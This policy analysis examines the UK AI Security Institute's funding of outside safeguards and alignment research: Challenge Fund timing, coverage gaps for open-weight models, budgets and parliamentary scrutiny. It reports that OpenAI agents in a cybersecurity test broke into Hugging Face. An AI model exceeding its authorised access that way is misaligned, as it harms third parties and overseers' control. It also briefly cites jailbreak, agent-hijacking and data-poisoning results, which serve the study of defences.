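The funding calls from the AI Security Institute (AISI) closely followed its stated needs. In its March 2025 note, AISI warned that the gap between what AI can do and the measures that reduce its risks was "growing fast", and it presented the Challenge Fund as a way to get more research on the problem. On the fund's grants page, AISI referred applicants to its problem books and research statements for ideas, and it listed research "aligned with AISI's strategic focus areas" among the fund's aims. AISI published a new research agenda in May and revised the fund's priorities to match within weeks.

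The call did less to rank those needs. Safeguards shared £5 million with three other subjects. The published terms set aside no money for work on open-weight models, which AISI's own safeguards team had placed below its two main goals. If AISI wanted outsiders to cover what its staff couldn't, it could simply have set aside £1 million for that work.

Most of the Systemic AI Safety Grants went to the research on institutions and infrastructure that AISI had asked for. The Challenge Fund was the grant programme that best matched AISI's safeguards needs, because it asked for safeguards research directly. But AISI hasn't published the fund's awards, so outsiders can't check whether they went to that research.

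The 2024 contracts matched AISI's needs most closely, because a contract specifies what the buyer needs. AISI wanted new attacks on hosted models and ordered them from Pattern Labs. But contracts also make it easy to buy what seems urgent and then stop, and AISI isn't known to have signed a contract mainly for safeguards since November 2024.

### Did the money arrive in time?

For each threat, the table compares AISI's first known spending with an important later result, and shows whether an outside researcher could have applied for a safeguards grant when that result came out.

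| Threat | First known AISI spending on outsiders | Later result | Was a safeguards grant open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of hosted models | Contracts from January 2024 | December 2025: AISI reports universal jailbreaks in every system tested | No |
| Agent hijacking | Pattern Labs contract, September 2024 | January 2025: new attacks hijack an agent 81% of the time | No, but the Challenge Fund opened in March |
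| Data poisoning | Pattern Labs contract, September 2024 | October 2025: about 250 documents can poison a model | No |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Pattern Labs contract, September 2024, with Llama 2 as one target | 2026: open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks | No |

The contracts were early. AISI had ordered work on prompt injection and poisoning before either produced its most worrying public results.

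The grants were badly timed, largely because the Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025 instead of 31 March 2026, the original deadline. If it had stayed open until then, the poisoning study and the trends report would both have come out while researchers could still apply. Under the faster timetable AISI later adopted, a team that read the poisoning study in October 2025 and applied in November could have started work by about February.

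AISI had a reasonable excuse if good applications had already used up the money, but a fund meant to respond to a fast-changing field could hold some back. Reserving £1 million for threats discovered after the launch would have let AISI fund between five and 20 later projects in place of the same number of early ones.

The dates when grant-holders received their money can't be established. The July notice on Contracts Finder lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and end of the contract, which is probably a placeholder. The Systemic AI Safety Grants are easier to date. With the Oxford team's attack on agents, AISI probably backed a line of research that was already going well.

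### Which results reached the tests?

The clearest successes are AgentHarm's private tasks and the attack data from Gray Swan's contests. In both cases, somebody agreed in advance what AISI would receive and in what form.

AISI hasn't named a Challenge Fund grant whose results it used to test a model. The Oxford images are well suited to testing any open model that operates a computer from screenshots, and Southampton's photographs could be used to test whether a new chatbot helps stalkers find people. AISI hasn't said whether it uses either. Imperial's system for sealing programs is less relevant here because cloud providers are the ones who need to adopt it.

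Academic results often fail to reach testers for practical reasons, such as code that runs only on the university's machines or was written by a student who has since left. The Challenge Fund's research sponsors could have helped, but the Systemic AI Safety Grants seem to have had no such link to AISI's testers. A cheap remedy would be to require every safeguards grant to deliver a set of attacks or measurements that runs in Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and to pay for the extra month of programming.

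### Where the gaps are

The next table covers AISI's known work with outsiders. A gap means that no project of that kind is publicly known.

| Threat | Contracts | Grants | Contests and bounties | Joint projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of hosted models | Well covered in 2024; little known since | **Gap:** the Challenge Fund invited it, but no award is public | Partly covered by direct attacks in Gray Swan's 2025 contest | Tests and repairs with OpenAI and Anthropic |
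| Third-party attacks | Pattern Labs | Oxford's work on agents that operate computers | Well covered by Gray Swan's contests | Poisoning study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute; hijacking tests with the American centre |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Llama 2 was one target in one contract | **Gap:** the Challenge Fund invited it, but no award is public | **Gap** | Data filtering with EleutherAI |

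Open-weight models have the weakest coverage, and the need is growing. According to the AI Security Institute, leading open models trailed leading closed models on cyber tasks by six to ten months through most of 2025, but the gap then narrowed to four to seven months. At the midpoints of those ranges, defenders have about five and a half months, down from eight, before a new ability becomes available in a model that nobody can monitor.

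A contest for this threat would differ from Gray Swan's by giving entrants a model's parameters and a fixed amount of computing power. They would try to restore an ability that the developer had removed, and whoever used the least computing power would win. Organisers could use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, such as facts about an invented chemical, so that publishing the results would help developers without helping anyone cause harm.

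These findings are much less certain for chemical and biological risks, where AISI could have a confidential contract that fills one of the gaps in the table. The conclusion about agent hijacking is fairly reliable, because AISI and its partners publish much of that work. The conclusion about open-weight models is less reliable, although AISI has published its research on filtering biological data, which suggests that it doesn't keep the whole subject secret.

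### The same questions in America and Europe

In the United States, CAISI has no grant programme through which to ask for the research it needs. The National Science Foundation's awards mostly concern tampered models, which are a real threat but not the one CAISI has tested most publicly. One of the awards, at Riverside, began five months after CAISI's hijacking experiment. CAISI receives contest data and Scale AI's chemistry questions, but there is no known arrangement for sending it the results of the foundation's grants.

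In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office wrote the risks it must police into a tender, so the tender matched its needs. FAR.AI's consortium is well suited to its lot, and the contract obliges it to deliver results to the people who will use them. The timing is less good, since the Commission invited bids in 2025 and will be receiving some of the work until about 2029.

### The Alignment Project

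AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025. It funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control, rather than on stopping people from deliberately misusing them.

| | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £5 million for four subjects | Over £15 million at launch; £27 million by February 2026 |
| Size of grants | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
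| Applications | Over 100 by June 2025 | Over 800 |
| Awards | Not published | 60, with a public list |
| Other funders | None known | 15 |

The first round drew applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of those who applied. As in the Challenge Fund, AISI staff helped shortlisted teams improve their proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full applications, which gives some protection against staff favouring proposals they had helped with.

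If the 60 projects shared the £27 million equally, each would get £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum. Some of the support may come as computing credits rather than cash.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the other funders, which include the Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million, reported in the British government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), is larger than the Challenge Fund's budget.

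The press release promised a second round in summer 2026. By August applications had closed, and the project's website described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the AI Security Institute still expected to run other academic grants. The website gave no reason. Alignment researchers have therefore lost their open programme, a year after safeguards researchers lost theirs.

Even a generous count puts funding for safeguards research at about £9.1 million, a third of the Alignment Project's funding. That count includes all eight of the 2024 contracts, the five Systemic AI Safety Grants that fit the loosest definition of safeguards research, and the whole Challenge Fund. The true figure is probably much lower, because several of the contracts also paid for other things and the Challenge Fund covered three other subjects. AISI's contributions to contests and joint projects would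 add something, but it hasn't published the amounts.

### Why did alignment get more?

AISI described safeguards research as "urgently needed" in March 2025, so the imbalance between its funding for safeguards and for alignment needs an explanation. The imbalance may not be a mistake, since alignment may be the harder problem and each pound may achieve more there.

Developers already pay for some safeguards. Anthropic built its own monitoring classifiers, and AI companies have sponsored Gray Swan's contests. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, runs a fund that awarded more than $5 million to 11 recipients, including a project at the California Institute of Technology to detect biological threats, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Companies also have far more to spend. Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded $12 billion last year, according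 to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), about 150 times AISI's annual budget.

This doesn't explain the imbalance very well, though. Developers pay for alignment research too, and OpenAI did so through AISI's own programme. The same industry fund paid Apollo Research, a non-profit, to build monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, work that is much closer to control than to misuse. If private spending were a reason to hold back public money, it would apply to both subjects. Private spending also can't justify neglecting open-weight models, whose safeguards bring their developers little revenue.

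A better explanation is that AISI does safeguards research itself. The Challenge Fund's £5 million was less than 8% of AISI's research budget for 2025–26, and AISI's own staff produced Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the study of protein models. AISI also has its own alignment team, but under the March 2025 note that team would break alignment into smaller problems and then "leverage the collective effort of academia and industry" to solve them. The note contained no such plan for safeguards. AISI seems to have decided early on that outsiders would do much of its alignment research.

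That division of labour makes sense for attacks on unreleased models, which require access that AISI can't give to 60 universities, and for alignment theory, which mathematicians can work on without that access. It makes less sense for cheaper monitors, agent benchmarks and data filtering, which outsiders can study on public models.

Secrecy could also have led AISI to fund safeguards research through contracts instead of grants, but then its safeguards contracts should have grown after the Challenge Fund closed, and the public record shows no such growth. AISI did have reasons for secrecy. It had to keep part of AgentHarm private, and it would be reckless to let a grant-holder publish a working biological jailbreak. AISI may have signed contracts that it was allowed to leave out of the public notices, but that is a guess, and most research on monitors or prompt injection wouldn't need to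 be secret.

Other funders' contributions explain much of the gap between alignment and safeguards funding. New partners joined the Alignment Project as it grew from £15 million to £27 million. AISI hasn't published how much of the total is its own, so the gap in British public spending may be much smaller than £27 million against £5 million suggests. Partners can't explain the whole gap, because AISI chose to build a coalition for alignment and never announced one for safeguards. Partners may have been easier to recruit for alignment, since sponsoring that research makes a developer look responsible, while sponsoring attacks on safeguards may bring bad publicity. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all put money into the 2025 contest, so a safeguards coalition was probably possible.

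The last possible explanation is a change in ministers' priorities, but that change came too late to have shaped the programmes of 2025. In February 2025 ministers were stressing crime, weapons and cyber-attacks, which should have favoured research on misuse. AISI launched the Alignment Project five months later. Ministers turned publicly towards autonomous AI on 12 October 2026, when the government promised to prepare for incidents involving AI agents and to consider stronger legal protection against loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The change may affect where the next grants go.

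The two best-supported explanations are therefore that AISI decided early to use outsiders for alignment research and that it attracted money from other funders for that work. Tight budgets may also have contributed.

### AISI's budget and the extra £120 million

The British government's 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT (2025), the former science department, published details showing that AISI's funding would fall from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in each of the next four years. The money was to "maintain current operations".

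If prices rise by 2% a year, the last instalment of a flat £60 million a year will buy what about £56.5 million bought in the first year. The initial cut of £6 million was also larger than the whole Challenge Fund. An institute with a shrinking budget would naturally protect its staff and its access to models before its grants, although there is no direct evidence that AISI closed the fund for this reason. Over the same period, the science department planned to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million to £400 million, so it was willing to pay for more outside research through other bodies.

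In October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to AISI's planned funding. HM Treasury didn't give a timetable, but if AISI spends it all by the end of 2029–30, the planned total for 2026–27 to 2029–30 would rise by half, to £360 million. Spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the new money would raise AISI's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

The announcement came after a summer in which security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models had increased pressure on governments to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In July, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August. No criminal had jailbroken the agents, so better refusal training against malicious users would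 have done little to prevent the break-in, but research on control and containment might have helped.

Much of the £120 million may not go to outside safeguards researchers. HM Treasury said the money was for testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards, but announced no share for grants, contracts or universities. AISI will probably fund some outside work, because it can't easily hire enough attackers to spend an extra £40 million a year. If it gave 5% of the £120 million to outside safeguards research, that would be £6 million, more than the Challenge Fund offered for all four of its subjects.

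Other parts of the Budget sound more relevant than they are:

- A £25 million "challenge fund" is for British companies and researchers who use AI to improve cyber-defence. It has no announced connection with AISI's fund of the same name.
- A new National Agentic Security Unit will get £40 million to detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to them, as Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported. It deals with agents already in use, so it may learn a lot about hijacking, but it isn't a research funder.
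- Another £60 million will go on AI research and government purchasing, according to Reuters, with no stated share for safeguards.
- The £165 million biosecurity programme will pay for detecting threats, monitoring disease and developing medical countermeasures.

The biosecurity money is relevant to open-weight models because it supports societal resilience, which is AISI's fallback if no safeguard on those models holds. A laboratory that detects a new pathogen early is useful whichever model the attacker used. Ministers have in effect put 33 times the Challenge Fund's budget into the fallback for one type of threat. These may well be the right priorities if built-in safeguards are as fragile as AISI fears, but that is harder to judge because nobody has funded a serious attempt to strengthen them.

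Misuse remains a problem. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber-attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His reported remarks didn't identify the model, so the attack could have involved a jailbroken commercial system, an open-weight model, or an ordinary tool with no safeguards to defeat. AISI would want different research in each case.

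### Who has checked AISI's spending?

Neither Parliament nor the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, is known to have published an inquiry into AISI's grants. Politicians and journalists have paid more attention to whether AISI has enough power. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose, and described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. The paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticised how easily ministers can change AISI's mandate, which is relevant to the grants, but it didn't review them.

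Parliament came closest on 30 November 2026, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, who had published a report on AI safety with colleagues two weeks earlier, asked how Britain would improve its defences against AI-enabled attacks and against systems that advance faster than the means of keeping them safe. Burnham replied by reading from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage Burnham read first, in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

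The same letter said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported. This is a good argument for more research, inside and outside AISI. Burnham responded mainly through diplomacy. He called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), and he wants a deal through the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

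Nobody with the power to demand an answer is known to have asked the government to defend its spending on safeguards grants in public. MPs could start by asking how many Challenge Fund awards AISI made, how much it paid out, and how many of the awards concerned safeguards. With £120 million on the way, they could also ask how much AISI intends to spend on outside research and whether any of that research will cover open-weight models.
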